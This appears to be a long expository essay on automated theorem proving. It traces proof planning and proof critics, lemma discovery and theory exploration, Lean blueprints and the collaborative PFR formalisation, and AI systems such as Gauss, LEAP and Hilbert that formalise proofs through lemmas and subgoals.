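The same theorem illustrates the one thing in CLAM that Bundy thought resembled goal interaction. The need for a case split may become clear only when the planner cannot continue, although the split belongs earlier in the proof. In Omega, this happens when the planner has to show that x ≠ a and has nothing to prove it from. It must then go back and introduce the two cases before that step.

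Omega used these methods to prove theorems that earlier general-purpose systems could not. In *Progress in Proof Planning*, Melis (1997) reported automatic proofs for the limit of a sum and the limit of a product, the second of which neither ordinary provers nor proof planners had been able to prove. Omega later proved all the limit problems that Woody Bledsoe had proposed as a challenge, along with many exercises from an analysis textbook. Bledsoe and two colleagues had already written a special-purpose program for such theorems, and Omega's researchers adapted its main technique, which rewrites a complicated error as a combination of simpler ones. People therefore supplied the idea for the most important split, and Omega worked out how to apply it and which values to use.

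A planner can also postpone a choice for too long. Omega's first planner filled in its placeholders only after it had dealt with every subgoal. This kept it from solving the textbook's exercise of proving that if f(x) has the limit l at c, then f(x + c) has the limit l at 0. Work on one subgoal had already established that a placeholder X had to be x + c, and another subgoal was to show that the distance between X and c was below δ₁. With x + c in place of X, that distance is |x|, about which the planner already had the information it needed. But it still treated X as unknown, found no rule that fitted, and stopped. Meier and Melis describe a successor, MULTI, that can interrupt its work on a subgoal, fill in a value that the solver has already determined, and then continue.

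This kind of coordination requires relatively little communication, because the solver needs only the inequalities that the arguments about f and g impose on D. But the solver has to be able to process those conditions, and Omega's was built for equations and inequalities between real numbers. If no available solver can combine P and Q, as when they are two requirements on the design of a program, someone choosing x has to consider both subgoals together or keep proposing candidates until one satisfies both.

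## Missing lemmas and the programs that look for them

Omega could put off choosing δ because δ was known to be a positive number that had to satisfy a few inequalities. A prover that needs a lemma has much less information to guide its search, since a lemma can be any statement.

Logicians describe the use of lemmas with the cut rule, which lets a prover derive a statement φ from assumptions Γ by choosing any statement ψ, proving φ from Γ and ψ together, and proving ψ from Γ. These two proofs are always enough to establish φ and can be done independently, but the rule doesn't specify how to choose ψ. Johansson points out in the 2019 survey *Lemma Discovery for Induction* that the rule can give the search infinitely many branches at a single step, some of which lead to lemmas nobody can prove.

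### What it costs to do without lemmas

First-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", doesn't need the cut rule. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that a mechanical procedure can remove all the lemmas from a first-order proof and leave a valid proof of the same theorem. Every formula in the new proof is a part of the theorem, with particular values in place of some variables. So a program can look for a proof by taking the goal apart and finding the right values, without having to invent any statements.

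But the proof may become far longer without lemmas. The philosopher George Boolos gave an example in *Don't Eliminate Cut* (1984). Suppose the number 1 has some property, and whenever a number has it, so does the next number. We want to prove that 2¹²⁸, which is 1 doubled 128 times, also has the property. First-order logic has no rule of induction, so a proof without lemmas has to go up one number at a time, which takes about 3.4 × 10³⁸ steps.

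With lemmas, the proof fits on about a page. A number is "safe" if it has the property and adding it to any number with the property gives another such number. Then 1 is safe. If x is safe, so is 2x, because adding 2x is the same as adding x twice. Since one doubling keeps a number safe, two doublings do too, and so do four. Each lemma uses the previous one twice, so seven of them take the proof from one doubling to 128.

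Lemmas about more complicated notions than "safe" can save even more. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed in 1979 that for some families of theorems, proofs with lemmas stay short while the shortest proofs without them grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. A tower of four 2s, each the exponent of the one below, equals 65,536, and a tower of five equals a number with 19,729 digits.

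Boolos's lemmas save so many steps because they are general. The answer to whether doubling keeps every safe number safe can be used many times, while the answer to whether 2¹²⁷ is safe can be used only once and leaves half the steps still to do. A tree of workers would therefore benefit in the same way only if the workers asked general questions, and it takes some thought to see which ones to ask.

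### Why induction needs new statements

Gentzen's procedure replaces a general lemma with the particular cases that the proof uses. This can fail when the proof uses induction, because how many cases it needs may depend on the number or list in question. Applying the definitions of rev and qrev a few times shows that they give the same result for a list of three items, but no fixed number of steps covers lists of every length.

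In *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic*, Moore and Wirth (2013) conclude that an automatic prover may have to invent new lemmas and even new concepts, because a proof by induction can't always be built from the parts of its theorem alone. They add that in practice this differs from first-order logic in degree, since hard first-order theorems often need lemmas too, just to keep the search manageable.

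The statement that a program has to invent is often stronger than its goal but easier to prove. Suppose the goal is to show that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. Induction on this statement fails because the hypothesis says only that the sum so far is some square m². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and m² + 2n + 1 need not be a square. Induction does prove the stronger statement that the sum is exactly n², because n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Moore and Wirth explain that an induction uses the statement as a hypothesis as well as a goal, so a stronger statement also provides a stronger hypothesis.

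This complicates the requirement that each part of a split be easier than the whole, because a person who judged the difficulty of lemmas by how much they claim would reject the one that works.

### A failed proof and its repair

CLAM's proof that rev(k) ++ l = qrev(k, l) for all lists k and l went smoothly, but few people would start with that theorem. Most would want to know whether the fast way of reversing a list gives the same answer as the slow way, which is the special case rev(k) = qrev(k, nil). Bundy uses this special case to show how CLAM can recover from a failure.

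In the step case, the hypothesis is rev(t) = qrev(t, nil) and the goal is rev(h::t) = qrev(h::t, nil). On the left, the definition of rev produces rev(t) ++ (h::nil), which contains the rev(t) of the hypothesis. On the right, the definition of qrev would produce qrev(t, h::nil), but the hypothesis covers only qrev(t, nil). If h is a and t is [b, c], for example, the hypothesis gives the value of qrev([b, c], nil), but the goal depends on qrev([b, c], [a]). CLAM stops because the fixed value nil is not a sink, so rippling can't move the difference there.

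At this point one of its critics takes over. Each critic has a precondition that describes one way for a method to fail, along with instructions for a repair. In this case a rewriting rule fits the goal and the only thing missing is a sink where nil stands. The critic therefore puts a new variable, l, in that position. It can't yet tell how l should enter the theorem, so it uses two meta-variables, F and G, for the unknown parts:

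F(rev(k), l) = qrev(k, G(l))

The left side also needs l, because the two sides must stay equal as l changes. CLAM now tries to prove this incomplete statement by induction, filling in F and G as it goes. In the table, F′ is another unknown, and the dots stand for an argument that turns out not to matter.

| Step | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the goal | F(rev(h::t), l) | qrev(h::t, G(l)) |
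| Apply the definitions of rev and qrev | F(rev(t) ++ (h::nil), l) | qrev(t, h::G(l)) |
| Let F(u, v) be u ++ F′(u, v), and regroup | rev(t) ++ ((h::nil) ++ F′(…, l)) | qrev(t, h::G(l)) |
| Simplify the left side | rev(t) ++ (h::F′(…, l)) | qrev(t, h::G(l)) |
| Let F′(u, v) be v, and G(v) be v | rev(t) ++ (h::l) | qrev(t, h::l) |

The choice of F in the third row comes from the regrouping rule, which applies only if the left side consists of three joined lists. The choices in the last row come from the hypothesis, which now matches the two sides when h::l replaces its free variable. Substituting these choices into the incomplete statement gives rev(k) ++ l = qrev(k, l), the theorem that CLAM could already prove. Setting l to nil then gives the narrower theorem, with the help of the small lemma k ++ nil = k, which needs its own induction.

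The operation ++ doesn't occur in the theorem that CLAM was meant to prove, so nobody could have found the stronger statement by rearranging the theorem's parts.

If CLAM had recorded only that the proof failed, it would have had infinitely many lemmas to choose from. Knowing exactly where the proof failed narrowed them to one general form, and the steps of the next attempt determined the remaining details. Similarly, when people divide up a task, a worker who can't do their part should report what stopped them in enough detail for someone else to change the question. Here the obstacle fits in a short message, such as "this position must be able to vary".

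### Other failures and other repairs

Most provers relied on their users for such steps. Ireland and Bundy (1996), in *Productive use of failure in inductive proof*, call them "eureka steps" and describe how to find them automatically from failures of rippling. Besides generalising a theorem, the critics could propose a missing lemma, a case split or a different form of induction, depending on which precondition had failed. Bundy mentions doctoral work by Jackson in which the program identified the gap and the user filled in the meta-variables.

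The simplest critic is for proofs that use the induction hypothesis but leave part of the goal unproved. Suppose a prover is given only the definition of addition and must prove that a + b = b + a. After it uses the hypothesis in the step case, it still has to prove that (b + a) + 1 = b + (a + 1). The critic takes this remaining equation as a lemma, and a second induction proves it.

Often the leftover must be generalised first, and for this the critics built on an older technique of Boyer and Moore, whose prover replaces an expression that occurs more than once in a stuck goal with a new variable. *The Boyer-Moore Waterfall Model Revisited* (Papapanagiotou and Fleuriot, 2011) gives the example of a program that tries to prove that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The program reaches the goal (m × n) + n = n + (m × n) and replaces m × n with a variable, so it now has to prove that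 the order of addition doesn't matter.

Moore and Wirth describe a more surprising case, in which the theorem is that the value of the Ackermann function is always larger than its second argument. Once the program has replaced the repeated expressions with variables and dropped the conditions that mention the function, it is left with the statement that if a < b and b < c, then a + 1 < c. Moore and Wirth consider this one of the most useful lemmas about the natural numbers, and all but the earliest of the Boyer–Moore provers find it without help.

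The same technique can turn a true goal into a false one. Suppose rotate(n, x) moves the first item of the list x to the end, n times. Rotating a list by its own length should give back the original list. An induction on this theorem gets stuck at the goal rotate(len(t), t ++ [h]) = h::t, where len(t) is the length of t. The Boyer–Moore prover might replace len(t) with a variable n, but then the statement fails for n = 0, when nothing moves. The lemma that works is rotate(len(x), x ++ y) = y ++ x, and replacing one expression with a variable can't produce it.

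A program can catch many false lemmas by trying them on random values. Papapanagiotou and Fleuriot added such a check to their version of the Boyer–Moore prover, but a few random values can miss a rare exception. For instance, the claim that m × n is less than m × (n + 1) fails only when m is 0. Johansson reports that the Boyer–Moore heuristics suggested false or useless lemmas so often that later versions left the choice of lemmas to the user. In one experiment, generalising only after an induction had failed worked better than generalising beforehand, which fits the idea that most of the information comes from the failure.

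### How often the cleverest critic helps

The most ambitious critic handles proofs that get stuck before the hypothesis becomes useful. It writes down an equation with the stuck expression on one side and meta-variables on the other, then continues the proof to try to fill them in. Researchers had long considered this promising but had seen few examples.

In *Dynamic Rippling, Middle-Out Reasoning and Lemma Discovery* (2010), Johansson, Dixon and Bundy tested the technique on 793 theorems from libraries about lists and natural numbers. They found six new cases where it applied. Seven cases from earlier work and five found by hand brought the total to 18, and the critic produced a complete lemma for 11 of them. The technique rarely applies because a stuck proof can nearly always still use its hypothesis, and then the simplest critic can take over. That critic is also much faster, taking under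 a second on average compared with up to 137 seconds for the technique.

Finding a lemma didn't always lead to a proof. In a representative set of 12 theorems, the critic found lemmas for nine, but the prover couldn't prove five of these, mostly because the lemmas were too narrow. To show that x + x is always even, for example, the critic proposed that x + (x + 1) = (x + x) + 1, which fitted only the failed proof attempt it had examined. This lemma is true, but the researchers had to prove it by hand, whereas the more general x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 has an easy proof by induction.

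### Proofs that never end

CLAM's critics depend on a method having clear preconditions and on one of them failing. Other provers may never fail in this sense and just keep going. *Adventures in Mathematical Reasoning* (Walsh, 2020) looks back on the divergence critic, a 1990s program that handled such cases by examining the output of the unending proof attempt.

The prover in question was SPIKE. When it tried to show that a function called double gives x + x, it produced one goal after another:

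double(x) = x + x

(x + x) + 1 = (x + 1) + x

((x + x) + 1) + 1 = ((x + 1) + 1) + x

SPIKE's definition of addition can handle "+ 1" in the second number of a sum but not in the first, so extra ones accumulate in the first number. The critic compares successive goals, marks what has been added, and looks for a lemma that would move it out of the way. Here it proposes (x + 1) + y = (x + y) + 1, which lets the proof finish.

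Walsh listed 30 theorems on which SPIKE ran forever. For each one, the critic suggested a lemma that stopped this, and with the critic's help SPIKE proved 29 of the theorems from the definitions alone. NQTHM, the best-known prover in the Boyer–Moore line, failed on 19 of the 30 under the same conditions. Walsh picked the 30 to illustrate the kind of failure the critic could diagnose, so these numbers don't give a success rate for theorems in general.

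Walsh also described several of the critic's failures. It sometimes proposed false lemmas, such as that adding an item to a list leaves its length unchanged, but a separate check refuted these. For one theorem, it detected a pattern and proposed a lemma when the proof was about to succeed without one, though the lemma did reduce the number of inductions from 16 to 7. For the theorem that x × y = y × x, the suggested lemma only led SPIKE into another endless sequence. But when Walsh gave the critic the output of NQTHM's failed attempt at the same theorem, it found exactly the lemma that NQTHM needed, so what can be learned from a failed proof seems to depend a good deal on which prover failed and how.

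In 2020 Walsh still thought that automated mathematics made too little use of failure. Mathematicians spend most of their time failing to prove things, and these failures often lead them to a proof or a counterexample.

### Collecting lemmas in advance

Another approach is to collect lemmas before any proof has failed. Someone starting on a new subject usually establishes basic facts, such as which operations commute, before attempting harder theorems. When programs work this way, researchers call it theory exploration.

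The main difficulty is that there are so many possible statements. QuickSpec, a program for exploring functions written in the language Haskell, deals with this by testing expressions instead of equations. Johansson describes how it works:

1. It generates all expressions up to a certain size, such as x, rev(x), rev(rev(x)) and x ++ nil, and puts them in one group.
2. It picks random values for the variables and calculates every expression. If x is [1, 2], rev(x) is [2, 1] and the other three are [1, 2], so the group splits in two.
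3. It repeats this with new values until the groups stop changing.
4. It reads off equations from the expressions that are still together, such as rev(rev(x)) = x.

A thousand expressions can form about half a million equations, but each round of tests needs only a thousand calculations. The results are still conjectures, because two expressions may differ on an untested value.

HipSpec, which Claessen, Johansson and colleagues describe in *Automating Inductive Proofs using Theory Exploration*, adds a prover. It first generates equations about the functions in a program, proves those it can by induction, and then uses the proved ones as background knowledge for the theorem the user wants. It proved most of the hard theorems on which Ireland and Bundy had tested their critics, including the one about rotating a list, for which it found every necessary lemma on its own.

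Johansson and colleagues had already compared the two approaches on their 12 theorems. With lemmas from IsaCoSy, an earlier exploration program, their prover proved eight automatically. With the ambitious critic, it found and proved the necessary lemma for only four. IsaCoSy can take several hours to run, but it needs to run only once for each subject, and its lemmas are useful for many other theorems. They are also easier to prove, since they tend to be more general than the critic's.

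Many of the lemmas are useless for the problem at hand. Hipster, a relative of HipSpec, discards as trivial any conjecture that a routine proof technique can settle and keeps those that need something harder, usually induction. CVC4, a prover that generates lemmas during a proof, typically adds only about three to the search at a time. It doesn't quite match HipSpec on Ireland and Bundy's theorems, which need slightly harder lemmas.

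Exploration works best for short, unconditional equations. Johansson puts the practical limit at expressions of about seven to nine symbols on each side. Statements with conditions are harder to test because random values rarely satisfy the conditions. For example, a proof that a sorting program works may need the lemma that inserting an item into a sorted list leaves the list sorted. A random list of eight different numbers has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being in order. Hipster can find this lemma, but complex conditions remain a problem.

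By 2019 Johansson considered the critics based on rippling largely obsolete, because simpler rewriting did well enough and exploration could find the difficult lemmas too. This counts against the idea that studying failed proofs is the best way to find lemmas, at least for small programs about lists and numbers. But exploration also relies on failures, because a single value on which two expressions differ rules out an equation, and a computer can find such a value in a fraction of a second. Where no such test exists, as when people compare two designs for a transit system, generating thousands of possible intermediate claims wouldn't help much, and a detailed account of where an argument got stuck would be more useful.

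### Lemmas from language models

Language models are another source of lemmas, since they are trained on a great deal of mathematics and can often produce useful ones. Fang, Sun and Xiong (2025), in *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers*, used a model to build a library of lemmas for CoqHammer, an automatic prover that works inside the proof assistant Rocq. They wanted CoqHammer to prove later theorems without the model, partly because running one is expensive and partly because companies may not want to send it confidential code.

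Their system, Strat2Rocq, asks the model to prove a theorem in ordinary English. The researchers treat each step the model takes without further explanation as knowledge that CoqHammer may lack. The model then generalises each step, writes it as a formal lemma and proves it, with up to eight rounds of repairs. Rocq checks the result, so a false lemma can't get into the library.

One theorem that CoqHammer couldn't prove is that x · xⁿ = xⁿ · x, even for kinds of multiplication where order usually matters. The missing lemma was x¹ = x, which came from the model's proof of a different theorem, x² = x · x. With this lemma, CoqHammer could write both sides as powers of x and add the exponents. The lemma's formal proof is a single command, so the hard part was realising that it was worth stating.

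Fang and colleagues worked with 2,394 theorems from four collections, including a verified C compiler. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote proofs with 8,714 steps, from which the system obtained 4,583 proved lemmas. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 9,947 steps, but they yielded only 3,085 lemmas. To test the lemmas, the researchers repeatedly extracted them from one part of the collection and tried to prove theorems in the rest. CoqHammer's success rate rose by 13.41%. The success rate of a system that writes proofs with a language model rose by 4.00%, so the model also benefited slightly from having its own steps saved as lemmas.

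The size of the library didn't cause much trouble, because CoqHammer selects a fixed number of relevant-looking lemmas for each theorem. This keeps the search small, but a lemma helps only if CoqHammer selects it.

About half of the model's steps never became lemmas. Sometimes the English proof was wrong. One exercise asked for a proof that a faulty rule of logic leads to a contradiction, but the model treated the rule as valid and stopped. In other cases the model used a fact without listing it as a separate lemma. For example, in a proof about powers it replaced n + q × n with (1 + q) × n, which could have been a lemma about numbers.

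The researchers considered having the model formalise each step separately, but they kept the whole proof in a single conversation, partly because the steps often depended on one another. The finished lemmas can stand alone, but the model needed to see the whole proof to write them.

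## Large formal proofs divided among many contributors

Once somebody has stated a lemma exactly, other people can prove it without seeing the rest of the proof. Mathematicians use this to divide long formal proofs among dozens of volunteers, many of whom don't know the argument they are helping to check.

### Blueprints

Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that a proof assistant can check. A blueprint is a written plan for doing this. It breaks the paper proof into definitions and lemmas, states each one in ordinary mathematical language, lists its dependencies and links it to code in the proof assistant Lean. Patrick Massot wrote the blueprint software in 2020. It draws the plan as a dependency graph, in which rectangles are definitions, ellipses are lemmas and theorems, and arrows run from each item to those that depend on it. An item turns green once Lean has checked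 it.

The software separately records what a lemma's statement depends on and what its proof depends on. Contributors can state a lemma about entropy, for example, as soon as someone has defined entropy, even if its proof will use six other lemmas. Lean also accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so contributors can use a lemma before anyone has proved it. A formal proof that relies on such lemmas is called a proof sketch. It is up to whoever writes the blueprint to make each lemma easy enough for one person to prove.

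### Three weeks on one theorem

Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (PFR) on 9 November 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *A-Team of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023). The conjecture concerns sets of n-bit strings, which are added position by position with 1 + 1 = 0. If A is such a set, A + A is the set of all sums of two members of A. A + A is usually much larger than A, but the two are equal if A is a subspace, meaning that the sum of any two members of A is also in A. The project's page, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, states that if A + A is at most K times as large as A, then A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a single subspace no larger than A.

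Four days later, in *Welcome!*, a thread on the Lean users' chat forum, Tao (2023) proposed formalising the 28-page paper. He was already confident that the proof was correct and mainly wanted to learn how such a collaboration works. Yaël Dillies set up an empty blueprint within 48 hours. Tao then filled it in from the paper, section by section, and created matching placeholders in the Lean files (Tao, *Blueprint is starting!*, 2023).

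Tao also posted lists of open tasks, with notes on how hard each was likely to be. *New version of "outstanding tasks"* (2023), from 22 November, lists 22 items. Contributors claimed a task by replying, and could hand it back. One self-described novice took a lemma and handed it back an hour and a half later, before going to bed. Sébastien Gouëzel claimed the last step, the derivation of the theorem itself, when most of the lemmas it relied on were still unproved. He finished it by 27 November, while other people were still working on those lemmas.

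Lean accepted the complete proof on 5 December, 22 days after the launch. Tao thanked 19 contributors by name in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (2023) and noted that many had worked on one piece without understanding the whole proof, or even being in roughly the right field. He called this "decoupling". Mathematicians could likewise improve the blueprint without knowing much about Lean.

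This is a far better result than Ought's relay of programmers achieved, but the tasks were very different. The PFR contributors had a finished proof, written by people who understood all of it, and an exact statement of what each of them had to return. The project is good evidence that people can divide the work of checking a known argument, but it provides little evidence on whether they could have found the argument this way.

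### Statements that had to change

Several of Tao's statements were slightly wrong, or correct but not quite what the next proof needed, as Massot had warned him at the start. Some lemmas lacked technical conditions, and anyone who added one had to check every result that used the lemma. The graph showed conditional independence, a relation between random variables, as defined before anyone had written a valid definition. The missing definition held up other tasks until Tao supplied it. Kyle Miller found that a task that looked like a routine combination of inequalities also needed an identity nobody had listed, and that identity became a new task.

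The change that took the most work concerned entropy, a measure of how uncertain a random variable is, on which the whole proof depends. On the first day, Tao had listed four levels of generality for defining it. The simplest was enough for PFR, but the contributors chose the next level, which allows any probability space but requires the variable to take values in a finite set.

A week after finishing, the contributors wanted to prove a related theorem about the integers. The variables in that theorem take only finitely many values, but those values lie in an infinite set, so none of the existing lemmas applied. Tao's *Entropy on an infinite type* (2023) describes how he changed the basic definition on a separate copy of the code, where he could break proofs without stopping everyone else's work, and then repaired the lemmas. Six days later the new version was in use. The repairs were needed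 even though the original lemmas were all true and general enough for the theorem they had been written for.

In the second phase, Paul Lezeau misread a minus sign in the blueprint as a hyphen. The blueprint gave two descriptions of the "dimension" of a set A, and one of them used the set A − A, which consists of all differences between members of A. Lezeau wrote a definition based on A alone, then couldn't find a proof that it agreed with the other description. The two disagree for the set containing only the number 1, where his definition gives 1 and the other gives 0. Tao (2023), in *Outstanding tasks, version 8.0*, noticed the mismatch while working on a later theorem that used both.

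The same thread has a case in which the plan was wrong. Thomas Bloom had rewritten part of a published proof to make it easier to formalise and taken an invalid shortcut. Mauricio Collares, who was proving the affected lemma, got stuck on one inequality and asked about it. Bloom replied a few hours later that the shortcut was his fault and that a short change should fix it. So people working on one part of a proof can find errors in the plan, provided they can reach the person who made it. In the stricter versions of factored cognition, a worker can return only an answer and would have had no way to ask.

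Handing over unfinished work was as awkward as it had been for Ought. Jonas Bayer gave up on one lemma after falling ill and running into technical trouble. When Dillies asked for his partial progress, Bayer thought the next person would do better to start over.

### Where the expert work went

Tao estimated that he wrote about 5% of the code. He spent most of his time on the blueprint and on coordinating people. The mathematically interesting parts of the proof were fairly easy to formalise, and the steps that mathematicians call obvious took longest, especially basic facts about independent random variables. Rémy Degenne contributed over 5,000 lines, all about the entropy notions in the paper's appendix.

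Massot thought that vague mathematical understanding limited speed more than trouble with Lean did, and that a detailed blueprint helps because writing it forces someone to remove the vagueness. If he is right, a project still needs an expert who understands the whole proof, but the blueprint lets that expert work it out once, in writing, for everyone else.

One person could develop the blueprint for a 28-page paper, but in the last days of the project Tao (2023) expected that a larger one would need a significant group just for that step. Massot made two points that also cast doubt on whether the approach would scale. A famous mathematician can attract 15 volunteers immediately while other projects move much more slowly, and mathematicians had posted at least 2,000 new papers during the three weeks it took to formalise this one.

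Tao's Equational Theories Project, which began in 2024, had far more pieces than PFR. Its contributors took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x · y = y · x, and worked out which ones imply which others. This gave about 22 million questions, all of which they settled with Lean proofs, most of them computer-generated. Each question was a separate, exactly stated task from the start, so nobody had to work out how to divide the project, whereas choosing the pieces was much of the work in PFR.

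### Sphere packing and Gauss

By 2026 AI systems could do most of the proving. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that in eight dimensions no arrangement of equal, non-overlapping balls is denser than the E₈ packing. She and Sidharth Hariharan began formalising the proof in early 2024. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that Gauss, a model built by the company Math, Inc., completed the formalisation in five days. The project grew from about 20,000 lines of Lean to 80,000.

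People had supplied the definitions, the statement of the theorem, a detailed blueprint and nearly two years of code. They had also made choices that don't appear in the original paper. Viazovska's proof integrates along paths in the complex plane, and the shape of the path doesn't matter mathematically. They made the paths rectangular because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contained the theorem they needed only for rectangles. They also replaced the last part of Viazovska's proof with a more algebraic argument by Seewoo Lee, which looked easier to formalise.

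The human team didn't know that Gauss was working on the whole theorem. *The Sphere Packing Project*, a post on the Lean community's blog, reports that Math, Inc. filled 30 gaps in late 2025 and then went quiet, and that Hariharan learned the rest over coffee in January. The team then checked that Gauss had not altered any definitions, that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and that the code contained no tricks to get around the checker.

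Much of the code was hard to reuse. Gauss repeated the same patterns where a person would have written one general lemma, proved special cases of results already in Mathlib, and proved separately that 4 = 2 + 2. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines. Hariharan and colleagues found it easier to generate the 80,000 lines than to reduce them to 60,000. Few people had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The volunteers formalized it to understand it better and to build a library that others could use, and a proof that nobody can maintain does little for either purpose.

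Gauss needed less help with the corresponding theorem in 24 dimensions. One of Math, Inc.'s researchers told Scientific American that the company gave it "the paper, nothing else". Gauss produced about 120,000 lines, and Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher dimensional sphere packing* (2026) gives the time as two weeks. However, the human-written definition of a sphere packing already covered every dimension, so Gauss probably didn't start from nothing.

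### Fermat's Last Theorem

Kevin Buzzard had planned to spend five years and £1 million on formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Spektrum's *Lean-Beweisprüfer*. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalised the theorem. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days with limited human guidance. By Math, Inc.'s count, the largest formalisations by human teams rarely exceed about 500,000 lines.

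*FLT* (Buzzard, 2026), a post on the Xena blog, explains that the model followed an account of Andrew Wiles's argument that three mathematicians wrote in 1995, not the more modern route that Buzzard's own project was taking. The model also formalised several advanced theories that the argument relies on. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) reproduces the model's plan. A human-written proof still supplied the overall route, as it had for PFR, but proving the pieces no longer required a large group of volunteers.

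### What Lean doesn't check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. The PFR project came close to such an error on 27 November 2023, when Tao wrote a version of the theorem for infinite groups. The set A still had to be finite, but his formal statement didn't guarantee it. In Tao's *Outstanding tasks, version 4.0* (2023), Massot pointed out the problem nine minutes later. Lean's function for the size of a set, Nat.card, returns 0 for infinite sets. If A is infinite, so is A + A, and the condition that A + A is at most K times as large as A becomes 0 ≤ K × 0, which is true.

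How much harm this does depends on the rest of the statement. If H and the number of shifted copies must be finite, as in the version the project adopted, the theorem is false for infinite A, and someone would eventually have noticed that it couldn't be proved. If they needn't be finite, H can be the entire group, whose size also counts as 0. The statement is then true for infinite A but worthless, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Contributors are therefore more likely to notice a mistake that makes a statement too strong than one that makes it too weak.

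Inside a proof, even the second kind is usually noticed, because a lemma that is too weak won't support the next step. Floris van Doorn, who had written the first formal version of the theorem in *statement of PFR conjecture* (2023), made a related point about definitions. Lean confirms that a definition used only in the proof is good enough to reach the final theorem, but a person has to read any definition that occurs in the theorem's statement.

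How much a person must read to check a result depends on the theorem, not on the length of its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check the statement in a minute and let Lean check the 13 million lines. Sphere packing takes more care, because the project had to define packings, their density and the E₈ arrangement. In its code, a packing has a minimum distance r between centres and balls of radius r/2. If someone had written r for the radius, the balls could overlap, and Lean could have certified a theorem about something other than sphere packing.

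Some projects add a file of examples proving that their definitions have the properties a mathematician would expect. As *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture* explains, the PFR project has gone further by adding a separate file that states its six main theorems using only terms from Lean and Mathlib. Readers therefore don't have to trust any of the project's own definitions. The file leaves out the entropy versions of the theorem because Mathlib has no definition of Shannon entropy.

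## Language models that prove theorems through subgoals

A blueprint lets dozens of people work on one formal proof, but somebody who understands the whole argument has to write it first. Since 2022, researchers have tried giving that job to language models. By 2026, systems that did this could prove competition problems that their models had failed to prove in 128 separate attempts.

They all use some version of the same loop:

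1. Try to prove the goal directly.
2. If that fails, write a proof sketch with a few unproved lemmas.
3. Give the sketch to the proof assistant, which checks that the lemmas imply the goal. If they don't, correct the sketch or write another.
4. Treat each lemma as a new goal and return to step 1.

The loop ends when every lemma has a proof, or when the system reaches a limit on time, cost or depth.

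Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, give an example from their system of that name, which researchers at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles built for Lean. The problem starts with an endless list of integers c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, where c₀ is not 0. The task is to show that for some k, the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + cₖxᵏ has fewer than k distinct real roots. LEAP's sketch defines K as c₁² − 2c₀c₂ and chooses k to be the larger of 2 and K + 1. It then assumes four lemmas:

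- If the polynomial doesn't have fewer than k real roots, it has exactly k of them, and its degree is k.
- If k is at least 2 and the polynomial has degree k and k distinct real roots, then k ≤ K.
- The chosen k is at least 2.
- The chosen k is greater than K.

The rest of the sketch is a proof by contradiction. If the claim were false for this k, the polynomial would have exactly k roots, so k would be at most K, but k is greater than K.

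All four lemmas are about the same k, but the sketch fixes k before it states them, so four people could prove them without consulting each other. This avoids the trouble that shared unknowns caused for earlier provers. But whoever writes the sketch has to realise in advance that K limits the number of roots. The last two lemmas are simple arithmetic, and most of the mathematics is in the bound k ≤ K.

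### From Draft, Sketch and Prove to Hilbert

Draft, Sketch and Prove (Jiang and colleagues, 2022) was an early system of this kind, though it wasn't recursive. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, used an informal proof to write a proof sketch for the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle's automatic prover, Sledgehammer, then tried to fill the gaps. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) points out that such systems split a problem only once, so a gap stayed open if it was too hard for the automatic prover. POETRY, from 2024, could split the gaps again, level by level. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) reports that this raised the length of the longest proofs from 10 steps to 26.

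Hilbert, which researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego developed for Lean, divides the work between two language models. A general-purpose model (the reasoner) writes the sketches, and a smaller model trained on formal proofs (the prover) tries to fill the gaps. The prover first gets four attempts at the whole theorem. If they all fail, the reasoner searches Lean's library for useful results, writes a proof in English and turns it into a sketch. It then rewrites each gap as a separate theorem with only the assumptions it needs. The prover therefore works from one self-contained statement and nothing else, much as workers are meant to in factored cognition.

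Lean can accept a sketch even if its lemmas are false. A false lemma can even make a sketch easier to write, since a contradiction implies anything. Some lemmas are true in ordinary mathematics but false as stated in Lean. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and (a − b) + b = a fails whenever b is larger than a.

Hilbert deals with this by having the reasoner check a subgoal after the prover has failed on it four times. The reasoner checks whether the statement is true, provable and correctly formulated. Besides plain mathematical errors, it often finds missing assumptions and problems with subtraction like the one above. If it finds a fault, Hilbert revises the sketch to correct it. The prover goes first because it takes less compute and because a proof establishes that the lemma is true. The reasoner can be wrong, so Hilbert may abandon a good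 split or waste effort on a false lemma, but it can't end up with a false theorem because Lean checks the finished proof.

If the subgoal passes this check, the reasoner tries to write a short proof of it. Hilbert stops these attempts once a failed proof exceeds 30 lines, because that length suggests the subgoal needs splitting. It can split subgoals up to five levels deep.

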